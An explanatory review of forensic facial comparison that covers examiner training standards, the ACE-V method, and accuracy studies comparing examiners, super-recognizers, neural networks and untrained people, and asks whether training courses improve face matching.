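Facial examiners may spend hours on a comparison, while a border officer takes seconds. Courts in many countries hear examiners' conclusions as expert evidence. Three bodies shape examiners' methods. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG) drafts guidance on comparing faces and training the people who do it. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) publishes best-practice guidance and runs tests for its member laboratories. In the United States, the Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC), which NIST administers, writes proposed national standards.

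### Assessors, reviewers and examiners

OSAC's *Guide for Role Based Training in Facial Comparison* (2021), a draft standard, defines roles by task rather than job title. Facial assessors make quick comparisons, for example at a port of entry or with a mobile device in the field. Reviewers usually work through candidate lists, and examiners compare features rigorously to reach a conclusion.

The draft's minimum training requirements for reviewers and examiners are more alike than these descriptions suggest. Both must show proficiency in the basics, the practical skills and the process through regular testing after their initial training. Examiners must also show proficiency in presenting evidence in court, while reviewers need only initial competency in this. The draft recommends aptitude testing before people start the work, and suggests recruiting examiners with a relevant degree or substantial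 experience.

It does not specify how long training should last. Noyes, Moreton and colleagues (2025) report in *A forensic facial examiner and professional team advantage for masked face identification* that examiners' training can take several years. In late 2026, NIST's *Facial & Iris Identification Subcommittee* still listed separate training standards for examiners and reviewers as under development.

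### How an examiner compares two faces

Facial examiners, like fingerprint examiners, work in four stages: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification (ACE-V). *Forensic Facial Image Comparison* (Dutot, Nordbjærg and colleagues, 2026) describes how six examiners at three border and immigration agencies in different countries applied ACE-V to one test case. The examiners compared a reference photograph with two photographs of the same person and, separately, with two photographs of someone else. The images were small, most about 200 by 250 pixels.

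A case manager first checks that the images are usable and removes case details that might bias the examiner. In the analysis stage, the examiner studies each image on its own and notes how resolution, lighting, camera angle or expression might hide or distort features. Dutot and colleagues recommend analyzing every image before comparing any of them, because familiarity with the reference face could affect what the examiner sees in the other images. One of the three agencies had not done this.

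In the comparison stage, the examiner compares the faces feature by feature, a method called morphological analysis. The checklist comes from the *Standard Guide for Facial Image Comparison Feature List for Morphological Analysis*, which the standards organization ASTM revised in 2026. It has three levels: components such as the ear, characteristics of each component such as the ear lobe, and descriptors such as the lobe's shape. The list is ordered from the top of the face to the bottom, not by importance.

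OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022) advises examiners not to sort features into types such as "round face" or "Roman nose", because different people classify the same face differently. It also restricts two older techniques. Examiners may lay one image over another only as an aid to morphological analysis, and only when both images have the same viewpoint. They may not use photo-anthropometry, which compares distances and angles measured on the photographs, because pose, lens and distance from the camera alter those measurements and research has found the results inconsistent.

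In the evaluation stage, the examiner decides how much each observation matters. A difference may come from aging or a change of pose, and a similarity in general shape may be a coincidence. In the test case's same-person comparison, three examiners noted that the neck looked broader in the second set of photographs, but they attributed this to age and gave it little weight. Three examiners also recorded the facial marks as dissimilar, but gave that little or no weight because the images were poor. All six correctly concluded that the photographs supported a match, and they were also right about the different-person comparison.

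The last stage is verification by a second examiner. OSAC recommends it for examinations, treats it as optional for reviews and notes that it rarely happens in quick assessments. OSAC counts both an independent analysis and a review of the first examiner's opinion as verification. An independent analysis is the stronger check, because a second examiner who has read the first opinion may be inclined to agree with it. In Denmark, a full comparison takes half a day and follows a double-blind procedure, according to Biometric Update's *Danish forensic procedure addresses subjectivity in face biometrics investigations*.

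### What the graded conclusions mean

Examiners usually report how strongly their observations support one explanation over the other. In principle, this strength is a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the observations if the images show the same person / probability of the observations if they show different people

A ratio of 1 supports neither explanation and corresponds to an inconclusive result. Ratios above 1 support a match, and ratios below 1 support a non-match. Examiners generally estimate the strength of the evidence by judgment and express it in words.

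Examiners have no standard scale for reporting their conclusions. Noyes and colleagues used an 11-point scale based on ENFSI practice, from −5 (extremely strong support for different people) to +5 (extremely strong support for the same person). The agencies in Dutot and colleagues' exercise each used a seven-point scale. A proficiency test by the American company Ideal Innovations (2022) used five points, from "strong support for common source" to "exclusion", so participants could rule a person out but could not declare a definite identification.

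The same number can also mean different things at different agencies. All six examiners in the exercise gave the matching photographs +2, which meant "moderate" support at two agencies but "strong" support at the third, with the chance of any other explanation "very small". A judge could therefore view equally strong opinions differently depending on which agency wrote the report.

### Accuracy with limited time

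Examiners were giving evidence in court well before researchers had measured their accuracy on any substantial scale. In an early comparison, *The effect of image quality and forensic expertise in facial image comparisons* (Norell, Läthén and colleagues, 2015), forensic experts and untrained people judged 30 pairs of images. The experts made significantly fewer errors and were better at recognizing when two high-quality images showed the same person.

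*Perceptual expertise in forensic facial image comparison* (White, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) tested a more international group at a FISWG meeting at the FBI Academy in Virginia. It compared 27 examiners, who averaged 7.3 years' experience, with 14 other attendees and 32 Australian students. The other attendees were managers, administrators and technical experts who knew the field but did not examine faces in their daily work.

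On the 40-pair Glasgow Face Matching Test, the examiners misjudged about 7% of pairs, compared with about 19% for the general public and 21% for the Sydney passport officers. They also misjudged about 7% of pairs on a new, harder test when they had 30 seconds for each pair. Their average AUC on that test was 0.94.

The examiners ranked first and the students last in all six test conditions, but the examiners were not reliably better than the other attendees when the body gave more useful clues than the face, or when they had only two seconds per pair. Scores also overlapped between the groups. When the researchers repeatedly drew one person at random from each group and compared their scores on the 30-second test, the examiner beat the student in 82% of draws and the other attendee in 62%.

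Unlike in casework, the examiners worked without digital tools and with limited time. The results measure how well they see similarities and differences in faces, and probably understate what they can do with their full procedure.

### Accuracy with normal tools

In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) let examiners work in their usual way. Examiners had up to three months to compare 20 pairs of faces with any tools and methods they liked, according to a reanalysis of the data by Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*. Twelve pairs showed the same person and eight showed different people. Participants rated each pair on a seven-point scale.

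| Group | People | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognizers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

The fingerprint examiners compare images professionally, but not images of faces. Their median accuracy was higher than the students' but well below the facial examiners'. General skill or care in comparing images may therefore explain part of the facial examiners' advantage, but probably not all of it.

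Accuracy varied widely within the groups. UNSW (2018) reported individual scores from about 50% to 100%. Some of this spread is due to chance, since 20 pairs are too few to measure one person's accuracy precisely. For example, an examiner who wrongly matches one in ten different-person pairs has a 43% chance of making no such error on a test with eight such pairs (0.9^8 = 0.43).

Noyes and colleagues ran a similar test with masked faces, using 61 examiners, 39 professional teams and 84 members of the public. Each of the 20 pairs had one photograph of an uncovered face and one of a face in a real mask. The researchers chose the hardest pairs from a larger set, and people in a pilot study got only 51% of them right. Examiners and teams had eight weeks to complete the test and could use their normal tools. The public had no time limit on each pair but took the test online in one sitting.

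| Group | Correct | Wrong | "No support" either way | Different-person pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 57.5% | 39.1% | 3.4% | 40.6% |
| Examiners | 74.8% | 16.4% | 8.8% | 15.1% |
| Teams | 79.6% | 9.2% | 11.2% | 10.8% |

Examiners wrongly matched about one in seven pairs of different people, a much lower rate than the public's. Teams made fewer errors overall than examiners working alone, partly because they more often declined to choose. Agencies took part as teams or individuals according to their normal practice, so teams may also have had better members or procedures. Most teams consisted mainly of examiners, but some included reviewers or police super-recognizers.

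Only 22 of the 61 examiners scored clearly above the range of the public, by the researchers' test of individual scores. The small number of pairs makes such a difference hard to establish for any one person. Even so, the weakest examiners did worse than the best untrained people.

### Why examiners do better

The examiners' advantage seems to come partly from slow, deliberate comparison. In White and colleagues' experiment, their lead grew when the time per pair rose from 2 to 30 seconds. Everyone saw the same pairs in both conditions and did the 30-second one about an hour later, so practice may have contributed to the improvement. But practice would not easily explain why the examiners' lead grew.

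White and colleagues also showed faces upside down, which usually makes them much harder to recognize. Psychologists think this is because people normally take in a face as a whole. All groups did worse with inverted faces, but the examiners lost less accuracy than the students. This fits their training in comparing separate features, which are still visible when the face is upside down. The same training may also explain their success with masks, since an examiner can still compare the eyes, eyebrows and forehead. However, neither experiment recorded how examiners reached their answers.

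Examiners also state their conclusions more cautiously than other people do. Hahn and colleagues found that examiners most often rated same-person pairs +2 and different-person pairs −2, one step short of the extremes, while super-recognizers most often chose the extremes. Norell and colleagues found that experts became more careful when image quality fell, but untrained people did not.

The examiners made fewer errors than the public both because they were better at telling faces apart and because they were more willing to admit uncertainty. With the "no support" answers removed from Noyes and colleagues' results, the examiners were wrong about 18% of the time and the public about 40%.

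Researchers do not know how much of the examiners' advantage comes from training. White and colleagues think motivation probably differed between their groups but doubt that it explains the results, since motivated police and passport officers had done no better than students. Researchers would need to follow examiners from recruitment onward to separate talent, training and experience.

### Disputes over evidence in court

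Critics and practitioners disagree more about how much weight a court should give examiners' opinions than about whether examiners outperform the public. One difficulty is that there are no agreed figures for how common particular facial features are. DNA analysts can estimate how often an unrelated person would share a profile, but an examiner who finds the same nose shape and ear lobes in two photographs has no comparable data. Even with such figures, the examiner could not simply multiply them, because some features tend to occur together. Examiners therefore rely largely on experience to estimate how likely a coincidental match is.

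Dutot and colleagues, who are practitioners themselves, accept that the process is partly subjective. They reply that examiners can disagree about single features and still reach the same conclusion, because they give uncertain observations little weight. Their six examiners did disagree about features and reach the same conclusions, but the exercise had only two comparisons, and the agencies belonged to a group that meets regularly to align its procedures. In the larger 2018 study, agreement between pairs of examiners averaged 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hahn and colleagues call this fair agreement. At this level, the strength of an opinion can depend noticeably on which examiner gives it.

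Error rates can also be used to judge the value of an examiner's opinion, without data on how common each facial feature is. In the masked-face test, examiners gave some degree of support for a match on about 74% of same-person pairs and 15% of different-person pairs. They were therefore about five times as likely to support a match when the pair showed the same person, which is a likelihood ratio of about 5. The public's ratio was about 1.5, so their answers were almost worthless as evidence. A ratio of 5 is useful but far from conclusive. It averages weak and strong opinions on unusually hard images, so a strong opinion on good photographs should be worth more. To say how much more, courts would need results from images similar to those in the case.

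Dutot and colleagues note that researchers have published few validation studies of the method. OSAC's guide justifies the method partly by the collective experience of practitioners, and Viciano and Capasso (2021) call the FISWG and ENFSI guidance on standardizing comparisons vague. Proficiency tests do not make up for the shortage of validation studies. The Ideal Innovations (2023) test had 35 participants, who could treat it as a training exercise or take it without knowing it was a test. The company warns that the results are not an overview of the profession's work.

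The examiners in the larger studies may also be better than average. White and colleagues recruited at a standards meeting because they wanted examiners of the highest international standard. Phillips and colleagues sent invitations through FISWG and OSAC, and Noyes and colleagues recruited through ENFSI. Examiners who doubt their ability, or who work outside these networks, were less likely to be tested.

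Some criticism concerns methods that current guidance no longer accepts. For example, *Expert facial comparison evidence* examines gridlines drawn between two faces, and cites earlier experiments that found other "facial mapping" techniques unreliable. OSAC's ban on photo-anthropometry and limits on superimposition address much of this criticism, if examiners follow them. However, the OSAC guide is still a proposed standard, and the three agencies in the 2026 exercise had no accreditation for facial comparison. Courts also have no established certificate to look for. The *Facial Identification Subcommittee* of the International Association for Identification (IAI), a professional body, lists creating one among its goals.

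The best argument for admitting examiners' evidence is that jurors may otherwise compare the photographs themselves, and untrained people make far more errors. But this does not justify an examiner claiming near certainty. Because examiners' accuracy varies so much, a court also has reason to ask for the individual examiner's results on tests with known answers.

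## Super-recognizers: selection, police use and reliability

Super-recognizers match or remember faces unusually well without special training. The term comes from a 2009 study by Russell, Duchaine and Nakayama of people who had contacted the researchers because they thought they were exceptionally good with faces. They scored about two standard deviations above average on tests of face memory and perception, according to *Super‐recognisers in Action* (Bobak, Hancock and Bate, 2015). Psychologists now see super-recognizers as the top end of a continuous range of ability, so any line between them and other people is partly arbitrary.

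### Police units

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) first formed a team of seven, chosen from 134 officers with high success rates at rearresting criminals, according to IBTimes UK. A 2021 freedom of information request to Gwent Police quotes press reports that the Met's dedicated unit opened in May 2015 and that about 150 more super-recognizers worked in other departments. Unit members looked for wanted people at concerts and the Notting Hill Carnival. Between events, they went through more than 100,000 images of unidentified suspects. In 2017 the unit became the Central Image Investigation Unit, which recorded 7,354 potential identifications in one financial year.

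The Metropolitan Police dropped face recognition software at the 2018 carnival and sent super-recognizers instead, because the force thought they were better at spotting faces in dense crowds. It has since gone back to using software on crowds. It attributes more than 2,100 arrests to live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, and says that trained officers review every alert.

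Other agencies have used face tests to pick staff, including the Berlin and Queensland police and the Australian Passport Office. Thames Valley Police has about 20 qualified super-recognizers, the Slough Observer reports. One of them identifies suspects from images or goes out on deployments when her day job allows.

### Tests and cut-off scores

Few forces have disclosed how they choose super-recognizers. *Selecting police super-recognisers* (Dunn, Towler and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of a selection process. The New South Wales Police Force in Australia invited about 17,000 staff to take three online tests, and 1,670 completed all three. In the long form of the Cambridge Face Memory Test (CFMT+), people learn faces and then try to recognize them in increasingly difficult images. The Glasgow test measures face matching, and the UNSW Face Test combines a memory task with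 one in which people sort photographs by whether they show a target person.

The researchers set the threshold at 1.7 standard deviations above the published average. If scores follow a normal curve, about 4.5% of people exceed it on any one test.

| Test | Published average | Standard deviation | Cut-off | Police staff average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFMT+ | 69.6 | 11.5 | 89.2 | 70.0 |
| Glasgow Face Matching Test | 81.3 | 9.7 | 97.8 | 89.5 |
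| UNSW Face Test | 58.9 | 5.8 | 68.8 | 59.7 |

Fifty-four people qualified under a weak rule, which required their average across the three tests to pass the cutoff, and 15 qualified under a strict rule, which required them to pass it on every test.

The Glasgow figures show why a single test can mislead. One mistake on the Glasgow test's 40 pairs gives a score of 97.5%, just below the cut-off, so the test cannot separate very good matchers from exceptional ones. The police staff also scored well above the published average, so the cut-off was only about one standard deviation above their own average.

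Tests of face memory and face matching also measure partly different skills. Stantić, Pounder and colleagues (2025) found in *Individuals who are 'super recognisers' show superior performance on independent measures* that super-recognizers, as a group, do better on separate measures of face perception, memory and matching. But an individual may be outstanding at only one of these. A matching test is more relevant to reviewing candidate lists.

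### Why a selected group scores lower on a retest

Any test score reflects luck as well as ability. People who clear a high cut-off are more likely than others to have guessed well or had a good day, and that luck does not carry over to the next test. As a group, they therefore score closer to the average the second time, which statisticians call regression to the mean. For normally distributed scores:

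expected second score = population average + r × (first score − population average)

Here r is the correlation between two sittings of the test.

Suppose a test has an average score of 60, a standard deviation of 10 and a test-retest correlation of 0.77, about the figure for the GFMT2. A police force selects everyone who scores above 77, and those selected average 81.1. If they retake the test, their expected average is 60 + 0.77 × (81.1 − 60) = 76.2, which is below the cut-off, although nobody's ability has changed. Slightly more than half would not qualify the second time.

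Using several tests reduces the problem, because people are rarely lucky on all of them. With three equally reliable tests of the same ability, the correlation between two sittings of the whole set is 3r/(1 + 2r), or 0.91 in this example. On a combined scale with the same average and spread, the selected group would be expected to average 79.2 at the second sitting.

The New South Wales results show a similar drop. Dunn's team invited back the people who had qualified, and 38 took further tests many weeks later. Ten of them again scored more than 1.7 standard deviations above the mean on both memory and matching, 14 did so on matching only and two on memory only. The other 12, nearly a third, did so on neither. Luck does not explain the whole drop, because the follow-up tests were different and the comparison group consisted of students.

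The selection had still worked for most of the group, since all but two of the 38 beat the student average overall. On matching, the 38 averaged 1.68 standard deviations above the students, and the 11 who had met the strict rule averaged 2.07. A force that uses the strict rule therefore gets fewer but more reliable people.

### How accurate super-recognizers are

*Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers* (Robertson, Noyes and colleagues, 2016) tested four members of the Met's team in their usual office. The officers took the Glasgow test and a harder one that used photographs of male models, with hair, lighting and cameras varying between shoots. In a third test, they judged whether each pair of heavily pixelated images showed the same celebrity or a celebrity and a lookalike.

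| Test | Super-recognizers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow Face Matching Test | 95.8% | 81.3% (police trainees) |
| Models Face Matching Test | 90.3% | 73.6% (students) |
| Pixelated lookalikes, familiar celebrities | 93% | 73% (students) |

IBTimes UK reported that the team made only a quarter of the average person's mistakes. That is roughly accurate for the Glasgow and lookalike tests, but on the models test the officers made more than a third as many errors as the students. The study also tested only four people, whom the Met had chosen with an undisclosed memory test. According to Dunn's team, a larger test of ten Met super-recognizers by Davis and colleagues (2016) found a smaller advantage over ordinary people, of about 10 percentage points.

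Bobak and colleagues used a task closer to a face search. Seven super-recognizers and 20 other people looked for a target in arrays of ten faces that Bruce and colleagues had developed. Half of the arrays did not contain the target. When the target was present, the super-recognizers found it 94% of the time, compared with 81% for the others. When it was absent, they wrongly picked an innocent person 8% of the time, compared with 35% for the others.

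All seven had qualified on the CFMT+, a memory test, but only four individually outperformed the comparison group at matching by a statistically reliable margin. The other three may still have been unusually good, because with only 20 people in the comparison group, a person had to score more than two standard deviations above the group's average to pass. One who narrowly failed still outscored an estimated 97% of the population.

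Even strictly selected super-recognizers make many errors on difficult tasks. Dunn's team gave the New South Wales group a candidate list test modeled on the work of passport staff who look for identity fraud. Those who had met the strict selection rule averaged 73.4%, compared with 65.4% for the full group, and nobody got a perfect score.

### Comparison with examiners and neural networks

*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) compared super-recognizers with facial examiners and face recognition software. It first compared the scores of seven super-recognizers with published results for examiners and students. On a difficult matching test that showed bodies as well as faces, the super-recognizers averaged 97%, the examiners 90% and the students 82%. On the candidate list test, the figures were 76%, 69% and 46%. Neither gap between super-recognizers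 and examiners was statistically reliable, but with so few super-recognizers the study could easily have missed a real difference.

The researchers then used a larger sample and a proficiency test that ENFSI had given to forensic practitioners in 2018. Participants rated 20 difficult pairs, 13 of the same person and seven of different people, on ENFSI's 11-point scale from −5 (different people) to +5 (same person). The examiners and laboratories came from 27 departments in 14 countries and could use their normal tools for up to two months. Half of the super-recognizers had the same time limit, and the rest took the test online. The untrained group combined students with Met officers who had no professional experience of comparing face images.

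| Group | Number | Average AUC, as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic laboratories, deciding as teams | 19 | 97.4% |
| Facial examiners | 16 | 91.0% |
| Super-recognizers | 37 | 88.0% |
| Open-source neural networks | 10 | 87.6% |
| Untrained people | 106 | 76.2% |

The differences between examiners, super-recognizers and networks could be due to chance. But the examiners spent an average of 8.7 hours on the test, or about 26 minutes per pair, while the super-recognizers spent 1.1 hours, or about three minutes per pair. Other tests also show this difference in speed. When the New South Wales group had two seconds to judge each pair, it was more accurate than examiners, but with 30 seconds the two groups were about equal.

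Super-recognizers and examiners also made different kinds of mistakes. The super-recognizers leaned strongly toward answering "same person" (average criterion −1.08), while the examiners showed almost no bias either way (−0.10). Nearly a third of the super-recognizers' errors were "same person" answers of +4 or +5 for pairs of different people, an error no examiner made. The examiners answered "inconclusive" for 9.1% of pairs and the super-recognizers for 0.3%.

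The examiners made no confident false matches, which is encouraging, but the result rests on few judgments. Sixteen examiners each judged seven different-person pairs, giving 112 chances for such an error. Zero errors in 112 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, and the judgments are not fully independent because all the examiners saw the same seven pairs.

The 13 super-recognizers in the data that Hahn and colleagues analyzed also favored the extremes of the scale. The average agreement between two super-recognizers was only 0.26, compared with 0.48 for examiners, so the answer a police force gets may depend even more on whom it asks when it uses super-recognizers. Confidence was still somewhat informative, because in both groups the more confident people tended to be more accurate.

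The networks differed from both groups of people. For photographs of the same person, pairs that looked more alike to people also tended to get higher similarity scores from the networks (an average correlation of 0.27). For photographs of different people, pairs that looked more alike to people tended to get lower scores (a correlation of −0.19). This result also depends on only seven pairs, but if it holds more widely, a good human reviewer could catch some lookalikes that software confuses.

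### How super-recognizers look at faces

Recent work suggests that super-recognizers gather better information from a face. In an eye-tracking experiment, 37 super-recognizers and 68 typical viewers studied new faces for five seconds each, often through a moving window that showed only the part they were looking at. The super-recognizers looked at more points, spread more widely across the face. In *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition*, Dunn, Varela and colleagues (2025) used these recordings to reconstruct what each person's eyes had taken in, blurring the areas away from the points of focus. They then gave the resulting images to nine face recognition networks.

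The networks matched faces more accurately with the super-recognizers' images than with the typical viewers', and did worst with images built from randomly chosen points. Part of the super-recognizers' advantage came from having seen more of each face, but their images still raised the odds of a correct answer by about 4% after the researchers allowed for the amount of information. The effect is small, and because it comes from people learning faces for a memory test, it may not explain how super-recognizers compare two photographs side by side.

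Some of their advantage extends beyond faces. The New South Wales group scored 80.9% on a test of memory and matching for houses, compared with 68.4% for students. They were also better at matching bodies, though by a smaller margin than with faces. But they were no better than students at remembering the scene in which they had first seen a face, and both groups were wrong almost 40% of the time. A super-recognizer who correctly recognizes someone in security footage may therefore be mistaken about where they saw that person before.

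### Arguments over police use

Towler and colleagues recommend super-recognizers for jobs where decisions must be quick and missing someone is the worse error, such as surveillance, border control and the first review of search results. They advise against using them for court evidence or asylum decisions, where a confident mistake can do lasting harm. They suggest having a super-recognizer screen the candidate list, then having a facial examiner or laboratory team independently compare any suspected match.

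The later comparison is essential to this plan because a reviewer who leans toward answering "same" will turn more of the lookalikes on a candidate list into false leads. It is unclear how strong this leaning would be in practice. The seven people in Bobak's study showed no leaning on the arrays of ten, but the target was present in half of them, which may be far more often than in some police searches.

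Critics object that "super-recognizer" has no fixed meaning. Nador, Uittenhove and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Recognizers, or Su-Perceivers*, argue that selection procedures largely overlook differences between super-recognizers and between one person's skills. Their co-author Meike Ramon has proposed a formal standard, which requires superior scores on at least two of three demanding tests. The studies in this field have used very different standards:

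| Study | How people qualified |
|---|---|
| Robertson and colleagues | Interest in face recognition and an undisclosed memory test |
| Bobak and colleagues | Belief in their own ability, and 1.4 to 2.1 standard deviations above average on the CFMT+ |
| Hahn and colleagues | Employment as a super-recognizer, or a qualifying score on a face recognition test |
| Dunn and colleagues (New South Wales) | 1.7 standard deviations above average, across three tests or on each |
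| Towler and colleagues (24 of the 37) | Two standard deviations above average on each of three tests |
| Nador and colleagues | Superior scores on two of three tests |

Nador and colleagues recorded the brain activity of seven Berlin police officers who had met Ramon's standard, as the officers watched rapid sequences of images. Their brain activity differed from that of eight other people, but the differences were not specific to faces and varied from officer to officer. The researchers conclude that police need tests tailored to each role. The sample is too small to settle how super-recognition works, and the comparison group had not taken the selection tests. But the New South Wales retest supports the use of tailored tests, since many people who passed the screening did not excel at both memory and matching.

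There is much less evidence from police work. Police forces and their supporters mostly cite numbers of identifications. For example, one West Midlands super-recognizer has spotted more than 2,000 suspects since 2012, according to *Super Recognisers Tackling Violence Against Women & Girls (VAWG)*. Such totals do not show how many identifications were wrong, and they depend on how many images an officer sees and how many offenders the officer already knows.

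Metropolitan Police (2023) figures show that such identifications are spread widely among staff. In one London command, police circulated 2,872 images from offenses in 2022 and identified 1,325 of them. The identifications came from 379 users, in a command of about 2,150 people. A fair test of super-recognizers would compare them with colleagues who saw the same images and check both groups' answers against independent evidence such as fingerprints or DNA. Dunn's team acknowledges that it did not measure how its super-recognizers performed on the job.

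The lack of such evidence matters most in court. Robertson and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the Met's super-recognizers gave evidence based on their expertise. High test scores show that a witness is generally good at identifying faces, but not how much weight a particular identification deserves. Someone who reaches an answer quickly may also find it harder to justify than an examiner who has compared the faces feature by feature.

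The Metropolitan Police's *Retrospective Facial Recognition* policy now treats a match approved by a trained user as a lead that needs further investigation. Every match report must state that it is "NOT an expert facial comparison" and does not meet the evidential requirements for recognition in the police code on identification. Super-recognizers might become more suitable as expert witnesses if they learned examiners' methods, but researchers have not established whether training would make them more cautious. In Towler's study, the seven super-recognizers who worked for a police unit leaned toward answering "same" even more than those from the general public, so police work alone does not seem to teach caution.

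## Whether training improves face comparison

Agencies that want fewer face matching errors usually send their staff on a training course. Many treat completing one as proof of competence, and courts accept training as evidence of expertise. Yet Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, knew of only one earlier published test of such a course. In that test, psychologists in the 1970s found that police officers who had spent three days learning to notice, label and mentally exaggerate distinctive features did no better than untrained people.

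### What courses teach and who has taken them

Towler and colleagues reviewed the slides and online modules of eleven courses. Police, passport, border and security agencies in Australia, Finland, Britain and the United States ran nine of them, and a private biometrics company ran the other two. Most lasted one day. Weatherford and colleagues report that courses for facial reviewers last from one hour to five days.

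All eleven courses taught facial anatomy, told trainees to compare faces feature by feature, and included practical exercises in which trainees learned whether their answers were correct. Most explained how lighting, pose, lens and camera distance change the way a face looks. Many taught trainees to sort features into types, such as round, square or diamond-shaped faces, and to check whether the labels matched. Fewer than half mentioned that matching strangers' faces is difficult, and only two gave any error rates, although instructors may have covered these points in person.

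Little public information exists about how many staff have been trained, and according to Weatherford and colleagues, some agencies deliberately keep it private. The participants in Towler's tests give a partial picture. Of 204 staff at an Australian government agency, who had compared faces at work for an average of seven years, 99 had no previous training in it. At a British police service, 23 of the 32 people on a course already compared faces as part of their job, but only four of the 32 had ever been trained, so at least 19 had been making these decisions without training. Such figures may overstate the problem, because untrained staff are the most likely to attend a course.

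### Before-and-after tests of four courses

Towler and colleagues tested four of the eleven courses. Participants took face matching tests before and after the training. A control group took the same tests but did something else in between, such as a workplace safety course. Both groups practiced on the first test, so that practice is unlikely to explain any extra improvement in the trained group.

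| Course | People trained | Control group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, one hour each | 60 students | 30 | No improvement on any of three tests |
| Half-day course, in person | 204 agency staff | 42 | No improvement on any of three tests |
| Three-day course, in person | 32 police staff | 20 | Small improvement on the Glasgow test, none on casework images |

The results are good evidence that the short courses did not work, not merely a failure to find an effect. The data were 33 to 111 times more likely if the online courses had no effect than if they had one. For the half-day course, the data were 5 to 14 times more likely if it had no effect. Staff on the half-day course took the second set of tests the same day, so they had little time to forget what they had learned. Those with no previous training did not improve either.

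The three-day course introduced police staff to the detailed method that facial examiners use. Afterward, the trainees averaged 93% on a version of the Glasgow test and also improved on a test that mixed upright and upside-down faces. Both results only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers had not originally planned to look for the second. On image pairs like those in their own cases, the trainees scored 72% after the course and the control group scored 71%. Towler and colleagues suggest that these images may have been too poor for detailed comparison to help. If so, the method has limited value for staff who work with such images every day.

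The course also did not give trainees two traits that earlier studies had found in examiners. Turning the faces upside down reduced the trainees' accuracy as much as it reduced the control group's. Their ratings of how similar individual features looked were no better at predicting whether two photographs showed the same person.

Trainees could not tell that the half-day course had failed. Before the final tests, 93% of them thought it had made them more accurate, compared with 31% of a control group that had studied conflict resolution. An agency that judges a course by its participants' opinions could therefore keep an ineffective one for years, and might end up with reviewers who are more confident in their mistakes.

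### Why classifying face shapes fails

Sorting faces by shape helps only if different photographs of one person get the same label. Towler, White and Kemp (2014), in *Evaluating Training Methods for Facial Image Comparison*, found that they often get different labels. Participants disagreed with one another about face shapes, and often changed their own answers when shown the same photograph again. Training in the technique did not improve face matching. A reviewer who uses it may reject a true match because the photographs got different labels, or accept a false one because both faces seem "oval".

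### Feedback after every decision

People do better when they learn after each pair whether they were right. In *Feedback training for facial image comparison* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues gave 84 students the 40-pair Glasgow test. Half of them saw the correct answer after each decision, while the faces were still on the screen. That group's accuracy rose from 82% on the first eight pairs to 92% on the last eight. The other students stayed at about 85%, so practice alone did not help. On the last eight pairs, the two groups' averages differed by 0.59 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium effect.

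In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the benefit carried over to different images. They screened 1,440 students with ten difficult pairs and chose 56 who got every pair right and 56 who averaged 5.2, about what guessing would produce. Three to twelve weeks later, these students took the full Glasgow test, and a random selection from each group received feedback. Everyone then judged new faces without feedback, using photographs from the internet that varied widely in lighting, expression and hairstyle.

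Weak matchers who had received feedback outperformed those who had not by 0.86 standard deviations, with a sensitivity (d') of 1.45 compared with 1.16. Without a bias toward either answer, these values correspond to about 77% and 72% correct. Because feedback was randomly assigned, regression to the mean cannot explain the difference. Feedback gave strong matchers no advantage on the new faces.

The students judged the new faces right after the training, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts. *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy* (Towler, Keshwa and colleagues, 2021) describes other evidence on feedback as mixed. The professional courses also included exercises with feedback, but the short courses did not improve accuracy. These courses may have offered too few examples, or their trainees may already have been better at matching faces than the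 weak students who benefited.

Passport staff rarely learn whether their decisions were correct, so White and colleagues suggest adding short sessions with known answers to the staff's routine, as airports already do for security screeners.

### Ears and facial marks

A different approach is to teach people which features to compare. In a 2017 experiment, Towler, White and Kemp had examiners and untrained people rate how similar eleven features looked in pairs of faces. They calculated how well the ratings for each feature predicted whether the pair showed the same person. Examiners' ratings of the ears and of facial marks, such as scars, moles and freckles, were the best predictors. Untrained people said they relied more on the eyes and the shape of the face.

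Towler and colleagues used this finding to make a set of slides that took about six minutes to study. The slides contained instructions to compare faces feature by feature and rely on the ears and facial marks, a description of the parts of the ear, and worked examples. Another group received similar slides that emphasized face shape and the mouth, the features that had been least informative for examiners. A control group read about conflict resolution.

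In the first experiment, 60 students judged 84 pairs of faces before the training and 84 afterward. The second tested 121 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk on different photographs. In *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*, Carragher, Towler and colleagues (2022) later tried the same slides on 90 people who had to match a masked face to an uncovered one.

| Test | Trained on ears and marks | Control group |
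|---|---|---|
| Difficult pairs (AUC) | 0.83 to 0.88 | 0.87 to 0.85 |
| Glasgow test, 20 pairs each time | 81% to 86% | 79% to 76% |
| Masked faces | 72.2% to 75.8% | 72.7% to 72.1% |

Towler and colleagues describe the first two gains as 6%, which is relative to the starting score. On the Glasgow test, the gain was about 5 percentage points. In each experiment, the kind of training people received explained about 15% of the variation in how much their scores changed. The trained students in the first experiment started below the control group, so they had more room to improve, but the result held when the researchers adjusted for starting scores.

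The slides on face shape and the mouth did not help in the first experiment, and in the second they lowered Glasgow scores from 81% to 74%. Comparing features one by one therefore helps only if people know which features to compare. Participants again could not tell whether the training had helped them, and 86% of those whose scores fell thought they had become more accurate.

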